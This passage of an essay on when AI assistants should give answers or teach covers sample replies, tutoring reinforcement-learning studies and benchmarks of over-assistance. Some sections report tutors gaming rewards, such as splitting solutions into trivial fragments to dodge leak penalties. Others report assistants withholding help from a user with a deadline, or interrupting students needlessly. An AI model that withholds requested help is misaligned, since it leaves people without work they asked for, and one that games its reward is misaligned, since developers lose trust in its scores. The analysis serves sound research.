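> I've fixed the script. `drop_first=True` leaves out the first district alphabetically, Central, so every other district's figure is now a difference from Central. If next month's file includes a district called Airport, the figures will be differences from Airport instead.

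This detail of the repair is especially worth explaining because the mistake would cause no error message. The script would still run, but the district figures would all shift, and the office worker might report a change in the market that never happened.

The student has mentioned an exam in two days. Some of the problems in the script may have nothing to do with the exam, and the assistant can simply fix those:

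> I've corrected the file name. The other error could come up in your exam, so it's worth a few minutes. Your district column contains names, but the regression accepts only numbers. How could you represent three districts using columns of zeros and ones? You can try it yourself, or say "show me" and I'll work through an example with colours.

After the student has tried, the assistant should explain the recoding and then ask why one district has to be left out. If the student instead writes at midnight that they need the code now, the assistant can provide it and leave the practice for the next day:

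> Here's the corrected line, so you can get on with interpreting the results. It leaves out one district, and you may well have to explain why in the exam. You could try explaining that tomorrow without looking at this, and I'll tell you if you've missed anything.

The student gets less practice with this reply, but they don't have to argue for the code. The reply also includes a short test to do without the assistant, which would show the student whether they had understood the repair.

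The person who asks whether to resign presents a different problem, because p in the rule is the chance that someone wants to learn, and this person wants to decide. But the reasoning about questions still applies. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the recommendation. Their industry may hardly matter if they have already said how long a search is likely to take. How much they would mind running out of money could decide it, so the assistant can ask about that and attach a conditional recommendation to each answer:

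> Your savings would last three months, so the main risk of resigning now is running out of money before you find another job. Would that be worse for you than another six months in this job? If so, I'd stay until you have an offer; otherwise, I'd leave now.

Later the same person may write, "I've decided to go. Can you write the letter? I'm dreading telling my manager." The decision is over, so the assistant shouldn't reopen it without new information. They now want an output and, quite possibly, a skill:

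> Here's the letter. I've put your last day three months from now, as your contract requires. If you'd like to practise the conversation, you can start and I'll reply the way you expect your manager to.

### Two ways to get it wrong

At half past four, the office worker types "fix this" and mentions the deadline. The assistant asks what kind of values the district column holds. The office worker replies, "Text. Please just fix it", and the assistant offers another hint. At ten to five, the office worker deletes the column. The script then runs, but the manager gets an analysis of flat prices that ignores location.

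The first question was a mistake, but an understandable one if the assistant overlooked the deadline. The second is harder to excuse, because by then the office worker had said what they wanted. Withholding the answer taught them nothing and led them to a worse repair than the assistant could have supplied in seconds.

The opposite failure is less visible. A student asks the assistant to teach them regression without giving them full solutions. Ten messages later they paste in a new error and type "fix this", and the assistant returns the finished script. The student reads it, finds that it makes sense and thanks the assistant, but can't reproduce it in the exam.

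In the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict. But when it is unclear whether the person has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. By that standard, "Forget the teaching, I need the answer" would cancel a student's request for teaching, but "fix this" shouldn't, because the student may only be pointing to the next problem.

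Developers are likely to hear much more about the first failure than the second. The office worker knows at once that the assistant was unhelpful and may complain. The student was satisfied with the reply and may later blame the exam result on nerves or too little revision.

### Who should set the level of help?

People know their own goals and deadlines, so they seem well placed to choose the kind of help they get. However, they don't always know when to ask for it, as the students with hint buttons and the chess players showed. Software can decide when to help instead, but that can leave people feeling less in control.

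The organisation that deploys the assistant sometimes has a good reason to set limits. A school has to teach algebra, so it can reasonably provide a tutor that doesn't give out solutions. A hospital may need doctors who can work when the software is down. Askell and colleagues let businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does and what their users can change, as long as the restriction plausibly has a legitimate reason. The standard is roughly whether a new employee would accept the same instruction from a manager.

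An organisation's interests can also conflict with the person's. A company that charges for each request earns more from customers who never learn to manage without it. Even a school's well-meant limit on showing solutions can be wrong for some students. A student who has spent an hour on a problem and made four serious attempts may need to see a solution, and the school couldn't have known that when it wrote its instructions.

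The assistant can see the student's four attempts, so it is in the best position to choose the next hint, but it is poorly placed to decide whether the student should be learning algebra at all. This suggests that the person should choose the goal, an organisation can set limits where it is responsible for the result, and the assistant should choose how much help to give within those limits. If neither the person nor an organisation has said anything, the assistant has to rely on its best estimate and make it easy to correct.

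An assistant should also tell people when its help is limited. Askell and colleagues point out that users may not be able to see a business's instructions to Claude. Without an explanation, a student who keeps getting questions may think the assistant has misunderstood or can't solve the problem. A tutor can avoid this by saying, "Your school has set me up to give hints until you've made two attempts. After that I can show you a full solution to a similar problem." In self-determination theory, this counts as structure rather than control, as long as the student can understand the limit's purpose and the tutor doesn't shame them for asking.

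People can also set limits for themselves. Someone might tell an assistant on Sunday, "When I'm revising regression, make me try first," and then write on Tuesday at midnight, "Just give me the code." Under the 2025 Model Spec's rule, the later instruction overrides the earlier one. This seems right for an adult, since the assistant can't tell whether they have lost their resolve or changed their plans. It can remind them once of Sunday's request and then give them the code. Someone who wants a stricter rule would need a setting they can't change until morning.

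## How can an assistant be trained to choose well between directing and equipping?

An assistant will respect limits like these only if its training rewards it for doing so, but ratings given right after a response don't reflect later results, such as how the student does on the exam.

Suppose a rater scores the corrected code 0.8 and a hint 0.4, while the hint raises the student's chance of getting the exam question right from 0.3 to 0.6. If training also counted the exam result, with weight w, the two replies would score:

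- Code: 0.8 + 0.3w
- Hint: 0.4 + 0.6w

The hint scores higher once w is above about 1.3. In practice the developer never sees the exam result, so w is zero and the code scores higher. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing result, including a test of a simulated student and an estimate of how much a person's next choice matters.

### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with a language model playing the student. For the student, they chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and mathematics problems that it got right between 1% and 60% of the time. It made real mistakes on these problems, so they didn't have to instruct it to act confused.

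The tutor, another small model, talks with the student for up to 16 turns. The student then tries the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is the first part of the reward. Language models also judge whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was suitable. If any of them rejects the conversation, the tutor's reward drops by a fixed amount.

Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time after a tutor states the solution and 50% of the time after hints. With no penalty for stating the solution, the tutor's average reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.5 for hinting. A penalty of 0.75 lowers the reward for telling to 0.15, which makes hinting the better choice. Any penalty above 0.4, the difference between the two success rates, has the same effect.

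The tutor gets one reward for each whole conversation. For each problem, the training program runs eight conversations and compares each reward with the average. If the average is 0.3 and one conversation earned 0.5, training makes all of the tutor's replies in that conversation more likely. A question in the second turn can therefore get credit for a success in the tenth, which couldn't happen if the question were rated on its own. But a useless remark in the same conversation gets the same credit, and such errors average out only over many conversations.

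| How the tutor was trained | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges' approval only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

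Larger penalties mostly led to fewer leaked solutions and less student success. But student success was higher with a penalty of 1.25 than with 0.75, so small differences between settings may be noise. The tutor trained only on the judges' approval, which penalised giving answers but didn't reward student success, leaked very little but helped the student less than the untrained model did.

Some tutors with low penalties broke the solution into fragments such as "2+3=?", which avoided stating the answer outright but left the student almost nothing to work out.

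The test also had a serious flaw. The student answered the same problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in front of it, so it could do well without having learned anything.

### Testing the student on a new problem

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) replaced that test with one built on 8,671 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair need the same method but have different numbers or a different story. The tutor discusses one problem with the student, who then takes a test on the other. During the test, the student can see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's.

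The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

(success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 20% to 60% and one who goes from 80% to 90% have both made half of the possible improvement. The tutor must also tell the student only correct things and must not give away the solution. If it breaks either rule, it gets a fixed penalty however well the student does.

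These conditions were still needed with the new test, even though telling the student one answer doesn't answer a different problem. When Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor without the conditions, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with them. The students' gains were almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). Hiding the tutor's words didn't help much because a simulated student that had copied the method into its own replies could still read it there. Macina and colleagues conclude that training doesn't remove a behaviour for which the tutor isn't penalised.

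The reward also changed how the tutor taught, although it didn't name any teaching technique. In the largest version, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. However, the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Asking for independent work is the last step of fading, and it helps only over several problems, while each training conversation covered one. Training a tutor to fade its help would presumably require a reward that covers a series of problems and a test at the end.

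The results on other tests were good but uneven. On one collection of lessons, a scoring model rated the largest tutor's replies above a human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. On another, the figure fell from 84% to 82%. In conversations with a different simulated student, the tutor scored 0.96 out of 1 for guiding without taking over, compared with 0.60 for the untrained model. But the untrained model scored 0.90 when its instructions described what the judges were looking for. With the same instructions, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8 matched the trained tutor on this measure and beat it on two others. So capable models can already do much of this, but they have to be trained or instructed to do it.

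Rates of leaked solutions also depend heavily on the judge and the set-up. The same untrained model gave away 29% of solutions in the 2025 experiments and 93% in the 2026 ones, where leaving the student only a trivial step also counted as a leak. Neither team tested its tutor on people, which Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) say is common in the field. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, they found many evaluations of how well tutors appear to teach, but much less evidence of what people learn, and especially of what they remember later.

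### Training on teaching instructions

If a good instruction can bring out good teaching, a developer can train a model to follow such instructions closely. Google did this with LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model for education. Google had earlier collected lessons from contractors posing as students, but this data was too noisy for training, according to *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training with data from real learners.

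Google's LearnLM team describes the later method in *LearnLM* (2024). The team had concluded that good teaching varies too much between subjects, ages and cultures for a single definition to cover it. Each training conversation therefore opens with its own written instruction, such as not to reveal the answer, or to change topic after three correct replies. The model first learns to imitate the conversation that follows. Raters then score its replies by how well they follow the instruction, and the team uses these scores to train a preference model and in reinforcement learning. The instructions have to be specific, because the model learned to ignore vague ones, which didn't help it predict the reply.

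The team mixed these conversations into Gemini's ordinary training, so the model trains on both kinds of reply and can learn to choose between directing and equipping based on whether it has a teaching instruction. The office worker's request comes without one, so it should get an ordinary answer.

In 2024, education experts preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model it was based on (by an average of 13% on the LearnLM team's scale) and to GPT-4o (by 31%). Other experts had played the learners in the conversations being rated, so the comparison measures how professionals judged the teaching, not how much students learned from it.

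The reward measures whether the model carries out a teaching plan, so a bad plan produces bad teaching that scores well. It also leaves the choice between directing and equipping to whoever writes the instruction. A student who opens an ordinary chat and types "fix this" has no teacher's instruction, and LearnLM's training does little to make the model treat that student differently from the office worker.

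### Learning when not to step in

A tutor can follow its instructions perfectly and still talk too much. In an example from *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026), a student correctly works out that a printing bill comes to $270. The tutor, a model trained on example lessons, twice suggests that the student has made a mistake before accepting the answer.

They trace the tutor's readiness to step in to the example lessons it was trained on. In most tutoring datasets, every student message is paired with a teacher's reply. A model that imitates these replies learns what teachers say, but it gets no examples of a teacher letting a student carry on. The people who wrote the replies also usually had the correct solution and could always find something to add. The trained model learns to step in as readily as they did, but it doesn't have the solution they used to judge when stepping in was justified.

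DICE separates deciding whether to step in from writing the reply. The tutor first chooses one of six actions: accept the student's step and move on, correct the arithmetic, give a hint about the concept, answer a question, ask for a justification, or bring the student back to the current step. Accepting counts as not intervening, although the tutor sends a brief acknowledgement. Pal and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 20,477 points in lessons with one of these actions, and it labeled 39% of them as accept. The points come from a collection of 10,273 problems, each with an easier and a harder version, which also supplies the tests.

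The labels came from a model that had access to the solution, so it might have recommended too many interventions. To check, Pal and colleagues ran simulations from the same point with and without each intervention. A judge scored the simulated student's next message 1 for real progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. The value of an intervention is the average score with it minus the average score without it. For example, if four simulated students score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after a hint, their average is 0.75. If four others score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 after a simple acknowledgement, their average is 0.625, so the hint's value is 0.125. By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in the data made no difference or did harm.

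Training then weights each label by its value. A label to accept always gets full weight, while the hint in the example would get an eighth of that and a harmful intervention would get zero. Because the simulated values are noisy, a second term keeps the tutor from moving too far from the original labels. In one version, the finished tutor intervenes only if its preferred intervention is at least about 1.28 times as probable as accepting.

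Pal and colleagues tested the tutors in sessions where a simulated student had 20 turns to solve the easier, original and harder versions of a problem.

| Tutor | Sessions with all three problems solved | Average turns used | Sessions in which the tutor interrupted a correct student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model told to ask guiding questions | 21.6% | 18.0 | 88.0% |
| SocraticLM, trained on example lessons | 37.6% | 14.9 | 42.0% |
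| DICE, with the margin | 56.4% | 11.9 | 2.8% |

These are large improvements, but DICE relied on resources that a general assistant usually lacks. Its input included the correct answer, and a separate checker compared the student's work with that answer before the tutor could accept it. Without the checker, the rate at which the tutor accepted wrong final answers rose from zero to 29%. An answer key is realistic for a school's mathematics software, but not for an assistant that has to decide whether someone's half-written analysis of flat prices is going well.

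DICE also measures value only one message ahead. Asking the student to explain why one district has to be left out might slow them down now but help them in the exam, and DICE would probably score that request as worthless. DICE is therefore better suited to removing needless interruptions than to finding interventions that help later.

### Leaving the next choice to the person

Tutoring methods assume that the person wants to learn. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried an objective that doesn't require the assistant to know what the person wants. They define empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world, which means how much the actions and the later states reveal about each other. If A is the action and S the later state, it is:

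I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the outcome. Suppose someone is equally likely to press any of four buttons, so H(A) is 2 bits. If each button opens a different door, we can tell from the open door which button they pressed, so no uncertainty remains and their empowerment is 2 bits. If every button opens the same door, we learn nothing about which button they pressed, and their empowerment is zero.

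No program can calculate empowerment exactly for someone writing code, because it would have to consider everything they might write next. Ellis and colleagues instead use the fact that empowerment can't be greater than H(A), the entropy of the person's actions. When a person's next words are easy to predict, this entropy is low, so writing them gives the person little influence over the result. The assistant can write that part and stop where the text becomes hard to predict, because the person is more likely to be making a real choice there.

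For each training example, a finished program is cut at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each piece of text that follows. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, their running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.37. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. In the regression script, it might write the lines that load the file and stop where someone has to choose which columns go into the model.

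The method needs no ratings. The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming problems, with solutions written by a language model. In simulations, another language model played the programmer and could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 new problems with a trained assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, and 6.4% with the same assistant without this training. When a different model played the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%.

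Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people solve a programming problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One had the new training, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Most people (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and people accepted a slightly larger share (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. This is encouraging because it shows that people don't always prefer the assistant that does more.

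Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming, where problems are short and have a definite answer. They leave ordinary code, which differs a lot in style and difficulty, to future work. They measured what people liked and accepted, so the study doesn't show whether anyone understood their program better.

A deeper difficulty is that how predictable a line is doesn't always match how much it matters. The line that recodes the district column is routine, so a language model could predict it easily and the assistant would write it, even though the student needs to practise writing it. A variable's name can also be hard to predict and matter to nobody. The method is therefore better suited to someone who wants a program written their own way than to someone who wants to learn.

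Applying the idea to other decisions would also raise questions about whose choices count and for how long. Resigning gives up an option, so an assistant that tried to keep as many options open as possible might lean towards advising a person to stay in their job, whatever they valued. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that, in simulated grid worlds, an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment could reduce a bystander's.

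### Written principles and later judgments

A decision about a job has no correct answer to train on, but a developer can have a model rank replies by how well they fit written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution. This method can cover almost any request, although the ranking model may misjudge replies that contain phrases such as "but you know best".

LearnLM's trouble with vague instructions suggests that a principle such as "support people's agency" would achieve little by itself. The training data could instead include the same request in different circumstances, with different replies marked as better. For example, one person might paste a failing script and mention an exam on Thursday, while another pastes the same script and mentions figures due at five o'clock. Hints would be the better reply to the first and code to the second, so a model that always gave the same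 kind of reply would get one of them wrong.

The same idea could work with simulated users, some who want to learn and others who want a finished result. The assistant would have to tell them apart by what they wrote. Training would reward it when the learners succeeded without help and when the others quickly got a correct result. This would train the choice between directing and equipping more directly than the tutoring experiments do, because those experiments include no one who is right to want the answer. It is only a proposal, and its success would depend on how realistic the simulated users were.

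A developer could also follow up with real people later. The student could report after the exam whether they had managed the regression question, and the person who resigned could say three months on whether the advice had reflected what they cared about. These answers are closer to what the developer wants to know than a thumbs-up is, but few people would give them. To reliably detect a rise in exam success from 50% to 55%, the developer would need results from about 1,600 students in each of two groups. If one student in twenty answered the follow-up, that would take roughly 32,000 conversations per group. A large company could collect that many and use them to choose between two versions of an assistant, but it would be much harder to work out which reply in a particular conversation had helped.

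Training can simulate the consequences of a reply instead of waiting for them. The hindsight training in *RLHS* shows a rater what might follow from a reply before asking for a rating, so the rating depends less on first impressions. The method works only as well as the simulation, and it is easier to simulate whether a product has the features a customer wanted than how someone will feel about leaving a job.

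Later judgments have their own bias. A person who resigned on poor advice may happen to find a better job and praise the assistant, while someone who got good advice may have bad luck. People can also keep approving of a conversation that left them with a false belief, as in the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied. Waiting helps only if the person learns something in the meantime about how good the advice was.

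### Which hazards have appeared so far?

#### Withholding too much

Researchers have already seen AI tutors hold back too much in lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by LearnLM's developers and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a 2025 trial of LearnLM with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before sending it. They approved about three quarters of the drafts with little or no change, and 44% of their edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, or about one draft in nine. LearnLM's drafts often continued to explore why an answer was right when the pupil had finished and wanted to leave.

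The instructions for the trial told LearnLM to teach by asking questions, so its training may not be the only reason it did so. LearnLM also taught well when tutors corrected it. Pupils who had worked with it got 66.2% of the first questions on the next topic right, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had a human tutor alone, a difference of 5.5 points with a plausible range of −1.4 to 12.4. But the tutors' corrections included the changes of pace, so the trial doesn't show how pupils would have done if LearnLM had kept asking questions.

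Simulations have produced similar evidence. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested a later LearnLM model, it gave away under 1% of solutions but raised the simulated student's success by only 4.3 points. They suggest its training may penalise giving answers too heavily for students who need more direct help. However, all of these studies involved lessons, and none tested whether such a model would also withhold a fix from an office worker with a deadline.

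#### Exploiting the simulated student

In simulations, tutors have also earned rewards in ways their developers didn't intend, as with the arithmetic fragments and the solutions that students copied into their own notes. A tutor trained this way could plausibly teach people worse than its scores suggest, but no one has yet tested one on people.

The simulated student in both tutoring experiments has no lasting memory, so its "learning" consists of text it can still read, and it can't forget a method overnight. It also doesn't get bored as the British pupils did, so a tutor that practises only on simulated students has little chance to learn when to stop asking questions.

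Training with more realistic simulated students may help. *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (Niousha, Kang and Norouzi, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones on a programming course at Berkeley. Models trained on real students' attempts produced code much more like theirs than models that were only told to act like students. But at most 57.9% of the intentions in the simulated students' reasoning matched the changes that the real students made. A tutor that learns from simulated students to correct the wrong misunderstanding could score well in training but confuse a real person.

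#### Spreading the habits of a lesson

An assistant that has learned to ask guiding questions in lessons might start asking them outside lessons too, though this is mostly conjecture. The LearnLM team tried to prevent that by tying teaching behaviour to an explicit instruction and mixing ordinary conversations into the training, but it compared its model with others only on teaching.

The experiments with small tutoring models offer indirect evidence. Macina and colleagues found that describing good teaching in the instructions changed their trained tutor's behaviour very little but changed the untrained model's a great deal. The trained tutor already taught roughly that way, so this doesn't show that it would keep teaching if told to stop. But it does suggest that the tutor teaches this way without being asked, which would make it likely to do so when teaching isn't appropriate.

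Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues checked whether their tutors could still solve problems themselves. Reinforcement learning hardly affected this ability, lowering one tutor's score on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 75.4% to 73.6%. Training it to imitate approved lessons instead lowered the score to 66.0%. These scores don't rule out a wider habit of withholding answers, because a model can still be able to solve a problem but be slow to share the solution. To guard against this habit, a developer could include many requests like the office worker's in the same training, and penalise a guiding question there as heavily as a leaked answer in a lesson.

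## How can the choice between directing and equipping be tested?

A developer who penalises unwanted guiding questions as heavily as leaked answers still has to test whether the training worked. The test has to include both people who are right to want an answer and people who want to learn. Without the first group, an assistant that never answers anything could get a perfect score. Most current tests leave out one of these groups.

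### Do models step in too soon?

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, measured how readily models interrupt someone working on a problem. Their test, Int-Bench, has 1,500 problems, split evenly between mathematics, faulty code and brain teasers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plays the student and writes out its reasoning. A larger model plays the teacher. It has the solution, receives the reasoning 50 characters at a time, and either waits or steps in after each piece. It can step in only once, and the student then carries on with the teacher's message in view.

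GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the teacher. On average they stepped in on 90% of problems, after 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on every debugging problem, almost always after the first 50 characters, or about ten words. Adding an instruction to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference. In mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash interrupted 13% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2.

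Part of the high average may come from the set-up. A teacher that sees 20 pieces of reasoning has 20 chances to interrupt, so even with only a 10% chance of interrupting after each piece, it would interrupt 88% of students. But this can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because it usually interrupted at the first opportunity.

The help improved the answers. Of the interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, a net gain of 20 percentage points. However, the student did no better on new problems that needed the same skills. Teo and colleagues suggest that the advice was too specific to the original problem. But the student also gained nothing from seeing its own earlier attempt and whether that attempt was right, so it may just be a poor learner. The result is weak evidence about what the same advice would teach a person.

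In another condition, the teacher saw the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. The models then stepped in on 54% of problems overall, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So they can stay silent when shown that the student will succeed, but they usually help when they lack that information, and an assistant in ordinary use seldom has it.

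Fifty people also played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Twenty-five of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, and the table compares them with the models under the same condition.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
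| Interventions that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Interventions that came close to revealing it | 29.7% | 45.1% |

People had to type their messages, so some of them may have held back to save effort. About half had no teaching experience. GPT-5.2, which classified how much each message revealed, was also one of the models in the comparison. The differences in timing are large enough that these problems probably don't explain them.

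How often a teacher steps in is still an imperfect measure of too much help, because Int-Bench counts "Well done, that's right" as an intervention, although it doesn't take over any of the student's thinking. The other 25 people, who read the whole attempt first, stepped in on 40% of the problems that the student had solved, while the models never did. In a third of those cases, the people were praising or confirming the student's work.

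### Tests that reward holding back

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support people's capacity to shape their own future. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests for each of six behaviours, and o3, another OpenAI model, graded the replies of 25 assistants. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for every fault. The table gives the results as percentages of the maximum score.

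| Behaviour | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 81.4% | Claude 3 Haiku, 0% |
| Respecting the person's values | 42.1% | Llama 4 Scout, 66.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 14.5% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 85.3% | o3-mini, 12.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the person | 39.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80.5% | GPT-4.1 mini, 2.1% |
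| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1, 62.0% | Claude 3 Haiku, 8.9% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 93.5% | Grok 3, 9.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as insisting on buying only hexagonal furniture. Newer models weren't consistently better. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the two Claude 4 models scored 13% and 24%.

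In the learning requests, people ask for guidance and say they don't want the answer. For example, a statistics student asks the assistant to help them see why adjusted R-squared falls as they add variables, "without directly explaining it". A reply loses seven points for giving the answer, five for giving a method that leaves the student nothing to think about, and four for asking no guiding questions. The typical reply explained the steps in detail and then stated the answer.

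That is mainly a failure to follow instructions, since the request has already settled which kind of help is right and the assistant doesn't have to judge. If the assistant treated every request as a lesson, its score for learning wouldn't suffer, because no one in that part of the test has a deadline to meet.

The decision requests come from people exhausted by a serious choice, who beg the assistant to decide for them and say they will probably follow its answer. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that an assistant should leave such decisions to the person. A reply that makes the decision or pushes hard for one option loses eight of ten points. For example, an assistant might tell someone who couldn't bear to borrow money that, for this reason, it would stay in the job until they have an offer. That reply could score two even if it adds that the choice is important and theirs to make, and suggests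 talking to a friend. A careful list of considerations that brings the person no closer to a decision could score ten. The assumption that the assistant should not decide is easier to defend for some of the requests, such as a choice between two cancer operations, than for every important decision.

Sturgeon and colleagues later ran 600 of the tests on nine models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% across the six behaviours and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3%, while the other seven scored between 31% and 44%. They also compared an instruction to support the user's autonomy with an instruction to be direct and efficient. With the autonomy instruction, scores for leaving decisions to people were an average of 30 points higher, and scores for encouraging learning were 11 points higher. A company that builds on one of these models could therefore change how often the model makes decisions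 for people by adding a sentence or two of instructions.

To check o3's grading, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. Agreement between o3 and the average human rating was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 was closer to the average rating than a typical rater was, but people disagree a lot about which replies support someone's agency.

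### What tutoring benchmarks measure

Tutoring benchmarks have a similar gap. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. Only 14 studies had a tutor that estimated what the student knew and used that estimate to choose its help.

*TutorBench* (2025), one of the larger tutoring benchmarks, has 1,490 examples in six subjects, according to Scale Labs, which publishes its leaderboard. Many examples include photographs of students' work, and each has between 3 and 39 grading criteria. None of the first 16 models tested scored above 56%. MathTutorBench uses a scoring model that scores guidance above answers, and MRBench penalises tutors for revealing the answer. *Beyond Helpfulness*, by Yao, Zheng and Li, compares models' problem-solving and teaching scores on MathTutorBench.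 This comparison can identify a model that solves problems well but teaches badly, but it is less likely to identify one that withholds too much, because the teaching score favours withholding.

Benchmarks also tend to assume that students will cooperate. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), Neagu, Wong and colleagues analysed 9,490 chats from four benchmarks and five collections of real use. Students in the benchmarks mostly answered the tutor's questions, while real students often ignored them and asked for what they wanted. Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring the questions isn't necessarily bad, since the student may have a different goal from the one the tutor assumed.

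*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, comes closest to testing judgment. Its test, TutorMoments, uses transcripts of real one-to-one lessons, nearly all in mathematics. Experienced teachers marked the points where the tutor should have made the work easier or demanded more of the student, and the test includes 260 of each kind. A model reads the lesson up to one of these points, then takes over as the tutor for three turns, with another model as the student. The model being tested gets no credit if it does too much of the student's thinking.

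| Tutor | Supported the student when appropriate, brief instructions | Challenged the student when appropriate, brief instructions | Supported, with guidance on the tradeoff | Challenged, with guidance on the tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 20.8% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 8.5% | 83.1% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% | 15.8% | 88.5% | 64.6% |
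| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 4.6% | 77.3% | 53.1% |
| The original human tutors | 45.8% | 18.2% | | |

Ai2, the research institute that released the test, says that models told only to tutor well tend to help too much. These models are newer than the ones in Int-Bench, so the problem persists. The human scores are a low standard for comparison, because the teachers were looking for moments that the tutor had handled badly.

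Guidance helped every model a great deal, but a tutor can get credit at both kinds of moment by supporting and challenging the student every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds (zero means the mix was identical). With guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure rose from about 0.14 to 0.33. Claude Opus 4.8 taught much better with guidance, and its score for challenging students quadrupled, but its figure stayed at about 0.18, so by this measure it was no more responsive to the situation.

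Every student in TutorMoments has come for a lesson. A test for a general assistant also needs people who haven't.

### A test with matched requests

A developer could build a test from pairs of requests like those suggested for training. Both requests in a pair would include the same broken script, but in one the user mentions an exam on Thursday, and in the other, figures due at five. Because nothing else differs, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the mention of the exam or the deadline. Such differences can be small. In a study by Borchers and Shou that Adak and colleagues discuss, models' teaching changed little when the information about the student's errors or skills changed.

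Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, provides a way to score the pairs. Let H be the share of learning requests in which the assistant equips the person, and F the share of deadline requests in which it does so. The measure of how well it tells them apart is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the assistant equips people in 80% of learning cases and 30% of deadline cases, then:

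d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37

A second number measures whether it leans towards one kind of help overall:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 = −(0.842 − 0.524) / 2 ≈ −0.16

A negative value means that it leans towards equipping, in this case only slightly.

The table compares this assistant with three others. The last column is calculated from the illustrative penalties given earlier, 6 for answering someone who wanted to learn and 12 for giving a hint to someone with a deadline, with equal numbers of both kinds of request.

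| Assistant | Equips learners | Equips people with a deadline | d′ | c | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the cue | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 2.4 |
| Ignores the cue | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 | 5.4 |
| Responds, but leans towards hints | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 3.75 |
| Responds, but leans towards answers | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 2.1 |

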